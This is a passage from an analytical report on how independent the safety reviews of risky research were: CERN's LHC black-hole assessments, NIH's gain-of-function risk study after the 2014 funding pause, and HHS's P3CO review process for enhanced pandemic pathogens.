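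Giddings and Mangano next calculated how quickly a neutral black hole would grow if it got stuck inside the Earth, assuming the fastest growth known physics allows. The result depends on the total number of dimensions of space and time. For white dwarfs and neutron stars, they assumed the slowest growth.

| Total dimensions | Shortest time for serious growth inside the Earth | What the same holes would do to dense stars |
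|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 300,000 years | Destroy white dwarfs within a few thousand years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | Destroy white dwarfs on a similar timescale |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years, depending on the hole's mass | Destroy white dwarfs within about 80 million years of capture |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | Destroy neutron stars within about 10 million years of capture |

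With seven or more dimensions, the Sun would die before a black hole could seriously damage the Earth. With five or six, the time a black hole would need was "too short to provide comfortable constraints". Ruling out those cases required objects that would trap even the fast black holes made by cosmic rays.

A white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a star, packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. Slowing down a neutral black hole would take about 3 million kilometres of matter as dense as the Earth, but only about 1.5 kilometres at the density of a white dwarf's centre and less than a tenth of a millimetre in a neutron star. Once trapped, a black hole would also grow much faster in a white dwarf than in the Earth, about 19,000 times faster in the later stages.

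A white dwarf can serve as evidence only if it is weakly magnetic, because a strong magnetic field drains energy from cosmic rays before they reach the surface. It must also be heavy enough to stop the black holes and old enough that they would have destroyed it by now if the danger were real. The paper lists eight known white dwarfs that qualify, with masses of about 1 to 1.25 times the Sun's and ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. Since all eight still exist, cosmic rays must either fail to make stable black holes of this kind or make ones that cannot grow dangerously, and the same would be true of the LHC.

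Neutron stars are far denser, but all the known ones have strong magnetic fields. Giddings and Mangano avoided this problem by considering neutron stars that have companion stars. Cosmic rays hit the companion, and any neutral black hole made there can travel into the neutron star because magnetic fields don't deflect it. This argument also covers eight or more dimensions. However, it requires either that enough of the highest-energy cosmic rays are light nuclei or that there are enough energetic neutrinos to produce the black holes instead, and neither was certain in 2008. Giddings and Mangano therefore treated neutron stars as additional evidence.

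The white-dwarf argument avoids a weakness in arguments from the Earth's survival. *Probing the Improbable*, a 2008 paper by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes this weakness, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had pointed out in 2005. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Distant white dwarfs don't have this problem, because humans would still be here to notice if they were missing.

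It also rests on narrower evidence than the summaries suggest. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the paper cites a single survey from 2007 for five of the eight stars. A footnote in the paper mentions another measurement that gives the oldest star a lower mass. A mistake about one star would matter little, but a systematic error in the survey could remove most of the stars from the list.

### A fixed conclusion or a better argument?

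*The Black Hole Case* lists the arguments from 1999, 2003 and 2008 in a table, marking the first two "abandoned" and the third with question marks. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, wrote that the pattern could be seen as evidence of research aimed at a predetermined result. On this reading, CERN had decided that the machine was safe and replaced each justification when it failed.

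The table overstates the case, since the first argument was Brookhaven's and CERN never gave up the second. But from 2008 the safety case no longer depended on Hawking being right that black holes evaporate. Someone who only wanted to justify a decision could have relied on evaporation, which nearly all physicists still accepted. Giddings and Mangano also published findings that weakened their own side's arguments. They showed that the Earth's survival, CERN's simplest public argument, could not prove that neutral black holes were safe. They added that neutral black holes made by cosmic rays colliding in space would escape from the galaxy. The argument CERN's theorists had used against strangelets in 1999, that the products end up in new stars, therefore does not easily apply to black holes.

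The physics got stronger between 2003 and 2008, as it tends to under ordinary scientific criticism, but the expressions of certainty are harder to defend. The 2003 group found no conceivable risk when its case rested on an effect that nobody had seen, and the 2008 group found "no conceivable danger" with much more evidence. If that extra evidence was worth having, the 2003 group's statement was too confident.

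The wording became more certain as the work moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which leaves room for a tiny risk. The Safety Assessment Group's "no conceivable danger" leaves less room. The policy committee's panel called the observations "irrefutable" and wrote of "excluding any possibility" of danger. None of them gave a probability, so a reader could not tell whether they disagreed about the risk or expressed the same view more or less strongly.

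One of Johnson's complaints on this point is mistaken. He faulted the committee for citing the survival of the Sun because, he said, Giddings and Mangano had never used it to exclude a risk. They had used it to rule out danger from charged black holes.

### The charge that the work "brazenly lacks independence"

Johnson asked readers to imagine a drug company bringing a medicine to market based on safety assurances from five of its own employees. Those employees had relied on a paper by one of them and a scientist about to take up a visiting post at the company. Johnson said this would be "a scandal of epic proportions", and concluded that the collider's safety assurances rested on work that "brazenly lacks independence". He did not think the collider was likely to cause a disaster, and he took no position on whether a court should stop it.

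The comparison is fair about how the reviewers were appointed, but less fair about who else could have been chosen. A regulator can find pharmacologists who have never worked for a particular company, but CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come to it for their research. Johnson accepts that it might be impossible to find a particle physicist outside the wider circle of an experiment's friends, but he points out that CERN's reviewers also had direct ties to the laboratory.

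The critics' favourite quotation comes from Ellis, who told *Physics World* in February 2010 that there was no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and that they were "a foregone conclusion". He added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that the safety arguments were valid, a qualification that Johnson gives in a footnote. The full remark may mean only that the answer was obvious to a physicist from the start. Yet a reviewer who is sure of the answer has little reason to keep looking for faults once an argument seems to work. Ellis had also spoken as an advocate in August 2008, just after serving as a reviewer, when he told an audience at CERN that he wanted "to provide the ammunition" for convincing others that the machine was safe.

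CERN's best defence is that any physicist could check its safety reviews for mistakes. The reviewers posted their assumptions, equations and sources online, and *Physical Review D* published the black-hole paper. Their choice of argument also made checking easier, because a black hole's growth inside a star depends mostly on the long-range pull of gravity and the behaviour of ordinary dense matter, and astronomers who have never needed collider time can check both. The executive committee of the American Physical Society's particle physics division endorsed the Safety Assessment Group's report, and so did Britain's Institute of Physics.

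This openness protects the public only if qualified people do the checking. The papers were long and technical, and they came out in June 2008, less than three months before the planned start. A physicist who spent weeks checking them would have gained little by finding nothing, and could expect a hostile reception for finding a flaw. By Johnson's account, Ellis called the LHC's opponents "nuts". At the August talk, he asked for a show of hands from anyone who thought microscopic black holes would be stable, then joked that he was holding a laser.

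### Plaga's objection

Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who had left the Max Planck Institute for a job in the German civil service, took up the challenge within weeks, writing as a private individual. In a paper that appeared on 10 August 2008, he called the work of Giddings and Mangano excellent but argued that it left a residual risk of catastrophe, for two reasons.

Plaga's first objection relied on a model that Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms had published in 2002, in which black holes evaporate much more slowly than Hawking's formula predicts. Plaga calculated that such a hole could grow fast and give off energy equal to 12 megatons of TNT every second, while white dwarfs might survive the same process. His second objection was to Giddings and Mangano's assumption that a black hole must have at least three times the minimum mass at which quantum gravity takes over. Plaga thought this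 reasonable when planning a search for black holes but not when ruling out a disaster, because nobody can predict how smaller holes would behave and they might pass through a white dwarf. He proposed raising the collider's energy in small steps.

Giddings and Mangano replied 19 days later, a little over a week before the LHC was due to start. They said that Plaga had applied a formula inconsistently, and they made two further one-sentence objections, which they promised to explain later. They also accused him of misquoting them. He had left out the word "or", which if anything made their paper sound more careful than it was. They did not address his point about small black holes. Plaga corrected the quotation and defended his use of the formula in a second version of his paper, and the exchange ended there, according to *The Black Hole Case*.

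Casadio and Harms, whose model Plaga had borrowed, gave a better answer to the first argument in a 2009 paper with Sergio Fabi, which argued against catastrophic growth at the LHC. The paper does not settle the argument about size, to which Johnson had found no response from CERN as of late 2009.

The gradual start that Plaga wanted more or less happened by accident. Shortly after the launch, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units, and CERN chose to restart at half the design energy. The LHC did not reach 13 TeV until 2015. CERN made these decisions for engineering reasons, and the slower start would have given no warning of a black hole that took thousands of years to grow.

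### The lawsuits

Opponents also went to court, and *The Black Hole Case* follows four of their attempts up to late 2009:

- In Switzerland, a court dismissed a suit against CERN because a treaty gives the organisation immunity from legal process there.
- In Germany, plaintiffs tried to make their government use its membership of CERN to prevent running at full power. They lost, and in early 2009 their appeal was before the Federal Constitutional Court.
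- The European Court of Human Rights refused a request for emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons.
- In Hawaii, Walter Wagner, who had earlier sued over RHIC, and Luis Sancho argued that the US government owed the public an environmental impact statement because it had helped to pay for the LHC. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that American involvement was too small to give her court jurisdiction.

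Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that it belonged in the political process. By the time Johnson's article appeared, no court had issued an opinion on whether the collider was safe. CERN's own assessment therefore decided the question, as Brookhaven's had for RHIC.

Johnson believes that courts can and must evaluate such risks. He thinks a judge could do this without redoing the physics, by asking how new the underlying theory is, how often similar work contains errors, whether group loyalty could have discouraged doubters, and what the reviewers stood to gain. A court can investigate these questions by questioning witnesses and demanding documents. The answers can show that a safety assurance deserves less trust than the reviewers claim, but not that the experiment is dangerous. The court would still have to decide how much doubt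 is enough to halt a project worth billions.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues put the problem of trust into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The probability that matters to everyone else has to allow for the argument being flawed:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the figure in the report. P(not A) is the chance of a serious flaw in the theory, the model built from it or the calculations. P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if there is such a flaw.

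The following numbers are purely illustrative and are not estimates for the LHC. Suppose that a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that the chance of a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and that a flaw would leave a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The true figure is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the reviewers' estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

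An independent check can lower P(not A), the chance of a serious flaw, by an amount that depends on whether the checkers would make different mistakes from the original team. If a second team would catch nine out of ten serious flaws and finds none, P(not A) drops from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000, and P(X) drops to about one in 10 million. A second team that learned the same theory and makes the same assumptions might catch only one flaw in ten. If it found none, P(X) would be about nine in 10 million, barely lower than before.

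One in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Physics may do better, but the LHC's own construction involved a serious mistake. In 2007 a magnet unit burst during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had also missed the mistake, and the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the magnets, said his staff were "dumbfounded".

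P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate, and a physicist could object that it makes the formula arbitrary. A flaw in a proof of safety does not make a machine dangerous. Even if the white-dwarf calculation failed, a disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right kind and black holes that do not evaporate but still lose their charge. Ord and colleagues describe Giddings and Mangano's work as three successive arguments, each covering part of the risk that remains if the previous one fails, and they recommend this approach to others. It gives less protection where two arguments could fail together. The arguments for evaporation and against neutral, stable black holes rest on similar quantum principles, while the argument from stars is largely separate from both.

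Even so, they called for further work after the 2008 report, by a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics. For the expected deaths from the LHC to stay below 1,000 in a world of 6.5 billion people, the second term of the formula would have to be less than 1.5×10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw were as low as one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be under 0.15%, and nobody had offered an argument for a figure that low.

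They also wanted future reviews to use two teams, one to assess the risk objectively and the other to try to show that the experiment is dangerous, with each criticising the other. Francesco Calogero had suggested the same after the RHIC affair. CERN did not ask any of its reviewers to try to show that the collider was dangerous. Plaga came closest to doing this, in his own time.

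## The gain-of-function risk assessment commissioned by NIH, 2014–2016

Brookhaven and CERN kept preparing their colliders while reviewers considered whether the machines were safe. In October 2014, by contrast, the US government stopped new funding for certain experiments on dangerous viruses before commissioning a study of the experiments' risks. NIH, which had funded the experiments that began the controversy, managed the study.

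### The influenza experiments of 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people and does not spread easily between them. In the early 2000s it killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. In 2012 two research groups reported in *Nature* and *Science* that they had altered the virus so that it could pass between mammals through the air. NIH had funded the studies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Supporters of such work say it shows how a natural virus might become able to cause a pandemic. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape or that someone could misuse the published results.

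Before the papers appeared, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee of outside experts, whether journals should publish them in full. The board found legal and practical obstacles to publishing redacted versions. The researchers presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting that February and then revised their manuscripts (NSABB, 2012). The board then recommended publishing the revised papers in full.

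By then the viruses existed, so a review could affect only who read about them. In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, began to review some proposals before funding them. But its rules covered only two bird flu viruses and one kind of experimental result, and it had reviewed only a few projects when the pause began.

### A pause before the review

A series of accidents in 2014 revived the issue, although none involved gain-of-function experiments. In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead. In July, according to GAO, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found live smallpox virus in a cold room.

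On 17 October 2014 the White House science office halted new federal funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent, or more transmissible between mammals through the air. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The government also asked scientists to suspend similar work already under way, but did not require it.

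The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it believed the pause covered. NIAID read the wording broadly and at first stopped more projects than the policy turned out to require. It also requested exceptions, which only the NIH director could grant, for work it considered critical to public health or national security. NIH therefore decided which of the projects it funded to stop and which to exempt. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a working group's draft, called NIAID's process rigorous but noted that it lacked the legal, ethical and security expertise of the earlier HHS reviews.

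Because the government paused the work before reviewing it, a slow review held up the experiments. With a collider, a slow review favoured the experimenters, since the machine would start on schedule unless somebody found a reason to stop it. The pause gave doubters time to examine the evidence, but it also put pressure on the board to finish. At the board's last meeting on the subject, in May 2016, its chair, Samuel Stanley, worried that the pause was discouraging young researchers and urged the government to replace it as quickly as possible.

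The pause was also narrower than a ban. It left private money alone, and the board expected a new policy to replace it.

### Who chose, paid and supervised the reviewers

NIH commissioned the risk and benefit study from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland. It separately commissioned an ethics paper from Michael Selgelid of Monash University in Australia, asking him to compare ways of making the decision without recommending a policy. NSABB was to advise on the design of Gryphon's study and recommend how the government should evaluate future proposals. The National Academies held two public symposia to gather wider opinion.

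| Reviewer | Who made the choice | Who paid | To whom the reviewer answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Scientific | NIH | NIH | NIH's Office of Science Policy |
| Michael Selgelid | NIH | NIH | NIH's Office of Science Policy |
| NSABB | Secretary of HHS, after consulting agencies that conduct or support life science research | Federal government | Secretary of HHS, the NIH director and the heads of other agencies involved in life science research |

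The board was more separate from NIH than Gryphon was, but not fully. Its voting members could not be full-time federal employees, and most of the 22 who served in 2016 worked in the life sciences or medicine. NIH's Office of Science Policy staffed the board, and under the board's charter an NIH employee called its meetings and approved the agendas. NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, was a non-voting member while his institute was applying the pause.

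CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports that NIH awarded Gryphon the $1.1 million contract in March 2015. NSABB did not approve its advice on the study's design, published as *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* (2015), until two months later, though it discussed Gryphon's plan with the lead investigator, Rocco Casagrande, before voting. NIH staff then met with Gryphon weekly, and the board's working group saw draft sections.

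### How Gryphon measured risk

Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) lists the study's four parts: laboratory accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and benefits.

For accidents, Gryphon multiplied three quantities:

risk = chance of an infection outside containment × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × harm from a global outbreak.

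It then compared each type of altered virus with an unaltered, or wild-type, strain. Suppose a change to a virus has no effect on the chance of a laboratory infection, doubles the chance of an outbreak escaping and triples the harm. The risk is then 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 times that of the wild-type strain. This calculation doesn't require knowing how often accidents happen, because the same accident rate applies to both strains and cancels out, but without that rate the absolute risk remains unknown.

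Gryphon also compared the chance of infection when working with different wild strains. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its simulations.

| Virus | Biosafety level | Chance of a laboratory-acquired infection, relative to seasonal flu |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal influenza | 2 | 1 |
| Pandemic influenza | 3 | 0.10 (0.07–0.15) |
| Bird flu | 3 | 0.43 (0.21–0.90), mostly infections of wild birds |
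| SARS coronavirus | 3 | 0.03 (0.02–0.04) |
| MERS coronavirus | 3 | 0.01 (0.006–0.02) |

Level 3 laboratories have stricter containment than level 2, so the figures reflect working conditions as well as the viruses themselves.

Casagrande (2016) presented the main results to the board that January in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. Even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of accidents would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. An altered flu virus would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain if it spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected. Every other combination of traits that Gryphon considered would be less dangerous than the natural 1918 virus. Making a coronavirus more transmissible could raise its risk significantly, though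 not above that of the 1918 strain.

Deliberate acts posed a greater risk than the public debate had implied. Someone who stole a pathogen and secretly infected a member of the public would be much more likely to start an outbreak than an accidentally infected laboratory worker under health surveillance. Even one such act every 50 to 200 years would pose as much risk as accidents. Casagrande concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety.

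### What the study could not estimate

Gryphon had too little data on accidents to estimate the absolute probability of a pandemic with any confidence. It also could not convert results in animals into a rate of spread among people. It modelled the consequences of a deliberate attack that infected one or ten people, but the board saw no way to estimate how often such attacks would occur.

The board's working group found the relative figures hard to interpret because a small increase in a large risk may matter more than a tenfold increase in a tiny one. It treated increases of five to ten times or more as substantial and thought a doubling probably fell within the margin of uncertainty.

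The choice of baseline could also determine the result. For pandemic flu, Gryphon used the 1918 virus, reasoning that it posed the greatest known influenza risk and that the government already allowed research on it. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a milder pandemic strain carries one unit of risk, the 1918 strain 50 and an altered strain 60. The altered strain is 60 times as dangerous as the milder strain but only 1.2 times as dangerous as the 1918 strain, a difference too small for the study to detect. Gryphon found that almost no alteration significantly increased the risk of pandemic flu, and the working group attributed this partly to the baseline. Casagrande listed the issue on the agenda for a talk to the National Academies in early 2016.

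Much of the evidence also came from the people under review. To learn how often laboratories ran particular experiments and what precautions they took, Gryphon interviewed only researchers who did such work, because nobody else knew the details. The working group complained that the report did not always show how reliable the interview evidence was. Gryphon's study had no check on researchers' accounts of their own laboratories comparable to the one in Gujarat, where engineers could repeat an auditor's pollution readings.

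### Objections to NIH's role and to the treatment of benefits

NIH had funded the disputed research, hired Gryphon to assess it and supplied staff to the board that interpreted the results. Members of the public and groups representing them told the board they wanted a "truly independent decision-making process". NIH's arrangement did not meet that description, however good Gryphon's work was. At the board's final meeting Tyler John, who worked in NIH's bioethics department but spoke as a member of the public, suggested requiring researchers to obtain an independent risk assessment and include its cost in their project budgets. If the researchers chose the assessor themselves, this would have recreated the old system in Gujarat, where each factory hired its own auditor.

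The working group answered that Gryphon's analysis was comprehensive and objective. Gryphon had also published its draft in December 2015, and the board discussed it in open meetings. Outsiders had little time to comment, however. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, objected that he had less than a month before the January meeting to comment on a thousand pages, so he confined himself to the chapter on accidents.

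Better evidence of Gryphon's independence is that its staff criticised the board in public. Speaking in a personal capacity in May 2016, Casagrande said that the board's draft did not fit well with his findings on experiments that help viruses evade immunity. The draft also called the information risk small for influenza, SARS and MERS alike. But his January slides had described a significant remaining risk from the misuse of future coronavirus findings, though a lack of suitable animal models limited such work. Gryphon's staff did not always argue for more caution. Casagrande's colleague Corey Meyer asked the board to consider exempting two kinds of experiment that would not make a virus more dangerous than its natural form.

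The dispute over benefits was harder to resolve. Supporters said the research helped scientists develop vaccines and drugs and decide which natural viruses to watch. They also pointed out that natural influenza, which kills up to 500,000 people a year, was a greater danger than the experiments. Critics replied that nobody could reliably predict a virus's behaviour from its genes, and that safer research could bring the same benefits. Vaccine and drug developers were also divided over the benefits.

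Gryphon contacted every author who had published an argument on either side and investigated the arguments. It found some benefits that only gain-of-function research could provide, such as animal models of coronavirus disease and seasonal flu vaccine strains that grow better in production. It found few such benefits for pandemic flu. Gryphon did not estimate how likely any benefit was or how many lives it might save. The working group would have liked it to attempt these estimates, but accepted that Gryphon might have done the best it could with the available information.

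The assessment estimated relative risk, so it could not settle the central disagreement, which was about absolute risk. Some critics had published calculations suggesting a high probability of outbreaks that might kill hundreds of millions of people. Others thought that even a low probability of such a disaster was unacceptable. Without comparable figures for benefits, the assessment also could not show that the risk was worth taking.

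### What the board recommended and what the government adopted

On 24 May 2016 the board voted unanimously to send the government seven recommendations. The main one was an extra review, before funding, of what it called gain-of-function research of concern, meaning work reasonably expected to produce a pathogen that was highly virulent, highly transmissible and likely to spread uncontrollably among people. The board thought that some experiments should never take place but declined to list them. It set out eight principles that a project would have to satisfy, including that its benefits justified its risks and that no safer method was available that would answer the same question equally well. Reviewers would therefore have to weigh risk against benefit for each project, which Gryphon had been unable to do for the field as a whole.

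Researchers and their institutions would start the referral by identifying projects that met the definition. The funding agency would then check their judgement before a department-level panel examined the proposal.

The draft had also called for an "external advisory body" to evaluate the policy over time. NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) records that members worried the word "external" might imply a committee completely outside the federal government. Someone suggested "independent" instead, but the board deleted "external" without replacing it.

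The government adopted the main recommendation. In January 2017 the White House advised departments to set up pre-funding reviews. That December HHS issued its version, P3CO, which repeated NSABB's two-part description of a dangerous pathogen almost word for word. According to the Congressional Research Service, HHS was the only department to create such a process. NSABB itself was later given the job of evaluating the policy, and it presented preliminary findings in 2022.

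Other proposals made less progress. The board had asked the government to consider ways to oversee all such research, whoever paid for it, but GAO found in 2023 that HHS still had limited oversight of privately funded work. Gryphon estimated, also in 2023, that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens took place in the private sector. The board had also asked the government to consider a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents and near misses. In March 2025 there was still no single repository for such reports, so anyone repeating Gryphon's study would have lacked the accident rates needed to estimate absolute risk.

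## Review of gain-of-function research under P3CO, 2017–2024

P3CO, short for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, ended the funding pause in December 2017. From then on, a group of HHS officials would weigh the risks and benefits of each experiment that might create a pandemic virus before NIH or another HHS agency funded it. However, the group could review only the proposals that a funding agency sent it, and the agency did not have to take its advice.

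The policy applied to enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, or ePPPs. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2017) follows NSABB in describing a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Such a pathogen counts as enhanced if it results from making a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. The definition excludes viruses found in nature, however dangerous, and viruses modified for surveillance or vaccine production.

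### One proposal's route through the procedure

Suppose a university virologist asks NIAID for a grant to find out which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. A committee of mainly non-government scientists first scores the proposal for scientific merit, as it would any other.

If the score is good enough for funding, NIAID must decide whether the work is "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an ePPP. A programme officer makes the first check and passes anything that might qualify to a committee of NIAID staff and leaders, which decides whether the proposal needs departmental review. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) notes that the committee also tells researchers about their other options. The virologist could avoid departmental review by changing or dropping the ferret experiment, or by submitting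 a new proposal.

If the proposal goes forward, NIAID sends it to the departmental review group with a risk-benefit analysis and a plan to reduce the risks. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which like NIH is part of HHS, coordinates the group. The framework calls for members from ten disciplines, including biosafety, law and ethics, and for someone to represent the funding agency's perspective.

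The group can find the research acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable only if the researchers change certain experiments or take extra precautions. It must recommend against a proposal that fails any one of eight criteria.

The decision then returns to NIAID, which can follow or ignore the recommendation. If NIAID funds the virologist, it writes any precautions into the terms of the grant and checks that the laboratory complies. It also reports its decision to the review group and the White House science office. HHS officials told GAO that, while the White House was preparing its 2017 guidance, the National Security Council determined that only the funding agency could award the money or attach conditions to it.

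### The eight criteria

The criteria closely follow the principles that NSABB had proposed in 2016:

1. Independent experts, inside or outside the agency, have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible alternative would answer the same question equally well with less risk.
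5. The researchers and their institution have shown that they can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
6. The researchers will communicate their results responsibly.
7. The type of funding lets the government manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The third and fourth criteria are the hardest to apply, and the framework gives no method for measuring either. Gryphon had been unable to estimate the absolute risk of such research or the likelihood of its benefits, so the review group presumably relied on its members' judgement. For the two projects the group approved, ASPR reports the group's conclusion that no safer method would have worked as well, but not the group's reasons.

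### Four referrals in seven years

ASPR's *Research Reviews* lists every project that the group reviewed, all of them from NIH.

| Year of referral | Project | Group's verdict on the ePPP work, according to ASPR | What NIAID did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could spread through the air | Acceptable with recommended changes | Released the money in 2019 |
| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | Acceptable with recommended changes | Released the money in 2019 |
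| 2019 | Part of a programme of influenza research centres | Not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the other parts |
| 2024 | Not published | Not acceptable as proposed | Funded no part of the project |

The two projects from 2018 had already passed scientific review in 2013. When the pause stopped their gain-of-function experiments, their funding went to other work under the same grants. NIAID referred only two other proposals in about seven years and did not fund the ePPP part of either.

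The group's recommendations were not binding, but they had an effect on the two approved projects. GAO examined the paperwork and found that NIAID had added terms consistent with the recommendations, including extra reporting requirements.

### Two accounts of the 2019 verdict

The outcome of the 2019 proposal is less clear. GAO reported in January 2023 that the group had found the proposal acceptable for funding with additional measures to reduce risk. NIH told GAO that it then funded a revised version that replaced the ePPP work with other methods. According to ASPR's current page, the group found the ePPP parts "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed", and NIAID recommended removing them.

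In both accounts, NIAID did not pay for the ePPP work, but the accounts differ on who stopped it. In GAO's account, the reviewers would have let the work proceed with precautions, but NIAID was more cautious. GAO also counted only the two earlier projects as cases in which NIH adopted the reviewers' recommendation. In ASPR's account, the reviewers rejected the work and NIAID complied.

The two phrases seem to describe different verdicts. Under the framework, conditional approval and rejection are separate outcomes, and ASPR describes the 2018 projects as acceptable even though they also needed changes. The phrases could still describe a single verdict, since a proposal that needs changes is not acceptable as it stands.

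The recommendation itself would probably resolve the discrepancy, but HHS has not released it. ASPR explains that it does not publish information about unfunded proposals. This rule protects researchers' unpublished ideas, but it also hides the cases that would best show whether the group was willing to say no. From these two accounts alone, an outsider cannot tell whether the group rejected any ePPP work before 2024.

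### A review group without public names

In a 2023 audit, GAO criticised HHS for not publishing the qualifications or expertise of the group's members and not explaining how they applied the eight criteria. Under HHS's internal procedures, the group's chair selected the members and the assistant secretary in charge of ASPR confirmed them. The procedures were unclear about the selection criteria and how the chair was appointed.

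This secrecy also prevented GAO from assessing whether the group's members had enough technical expertise, one of GAO's five elements of effective oversight.

The chair told GAO that confidentiality protected members' privacy and the integrity of the process. HHS officials added that agency staff had faced threats to their personal safety because people believed they were involved in gain-of-function research. Officials gave different reasons for keeping the reviews themselves private, saying that publication could expose researchers' intellectual property and discourage frank criticism.

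The threats are a good reason to withhold names, but not to withhold a list of the group's specialisms or a general account of how it weighed risks against benefits. GAO recommended that HHS release non-sensitive information of this kind. It pointed out that HHS had already told GAO's auditors some of it, such as that the members were HHS officials and that they included a representative of the programme regulating dangerous pathogens.

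*Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) criticised HHS for approving ePPP experiments without notifying the public, which learned of the decision from a news report in 2019. Thomas Inglesby directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, and Marc Lipsitch was an epidemiologist at Harvard. They wanted HHS to identify the reviewers and publish its assessment of risks and benefits, including any dissenting views, before it funded an experiment.

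Inglesby and Lipsitch accepted that NIH should keep its reviews of ordinary grants confidential. If NIH chooses the wrong ordinary project, the main harm is that a better one goes unfunded. But research on an ePPP could kill people who have nothing to do with it, so they argued that public safety should outweigh researchers' interest in secrecy. The White House's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (OSTP, 2017) had already made a weaker call for transparency about funded projects "to the maximum extent possible".

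### What "reasonably anticipated" meant

GAO's other main criticism was that the framework set no standard for "reasonably anticipated", so HHS could not be sure that its agencies were referring every proposal they should. One expert told GAO that the phrase could mean an ePPP was more likely than not to result, while other people might take it to mean that one was certain to. Under either reading, a funding agency would not have to refer an experiment with a one-in-ten chance of producing a pandemic virus, although most people would probably want someone to review it.

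HHS and CDC staff acknowledged that the framework's wording was open to interpretation and said that more clarity would help, but NIH staff called the criteria well defined and adequate. Yet NIAID had written its own guidance on when to refer a proposal, telling staff to "err on the side of inclusion". GAO took this guidance as a sign that the framework was not clear enough.

It could also be unclear which virus the test applied to. The framework's definition applied to the virus the experiment would produce. But GAO described the policy as covering pathogens that already had the potential to cause a pandemic, and NIAID began its screening with proposals that involved such pathogens. The two readings differ for a virus that does not yet spread between people but might after modification, such as the H5N1 virus used in the 2012 experiments.

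### Whether a funder should control referral

GAO did not list a lack of independence among the policy's shortcomings. The review group was outside NIH, in line with the White House guidance. To reduce "perceived internal conflicts of interest", that guidance had encouraged departments to put oversight in offices that did not report to the head of the component proposing to fund the work.

Critics thought this separation came too late in the process. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University and a long-standing critic of such experiments, told a Senate hearing in August 2022 that P3CO had "existed primarily on paper" (U.S. Senate, *Revisiting Gain of Function Research*, 2023). Only three projects had gone to the review group by then, and he said NIH had failed to flag most of the others that the policy covered. He wanted review moved to a single federal agency that neither performed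 nor funded research.

The disagreement with GAO depends partly on whom P3CO was meant to oversee. If it was meant to oversee only university laboratories, NIAID was a separate body and could reasonably decide which of their proposals needed a closer look. But if P3CO was also a check on NIAID, which had chosen to support this kind of research, then NIAID was deciding when it would itself be reviewed. A committee of NIAID's own staff does not look "structurally distinct and separate" from NIAID, which is GAO's test. GAO described the committee in its discussion of independence but did not explain how it met that test.

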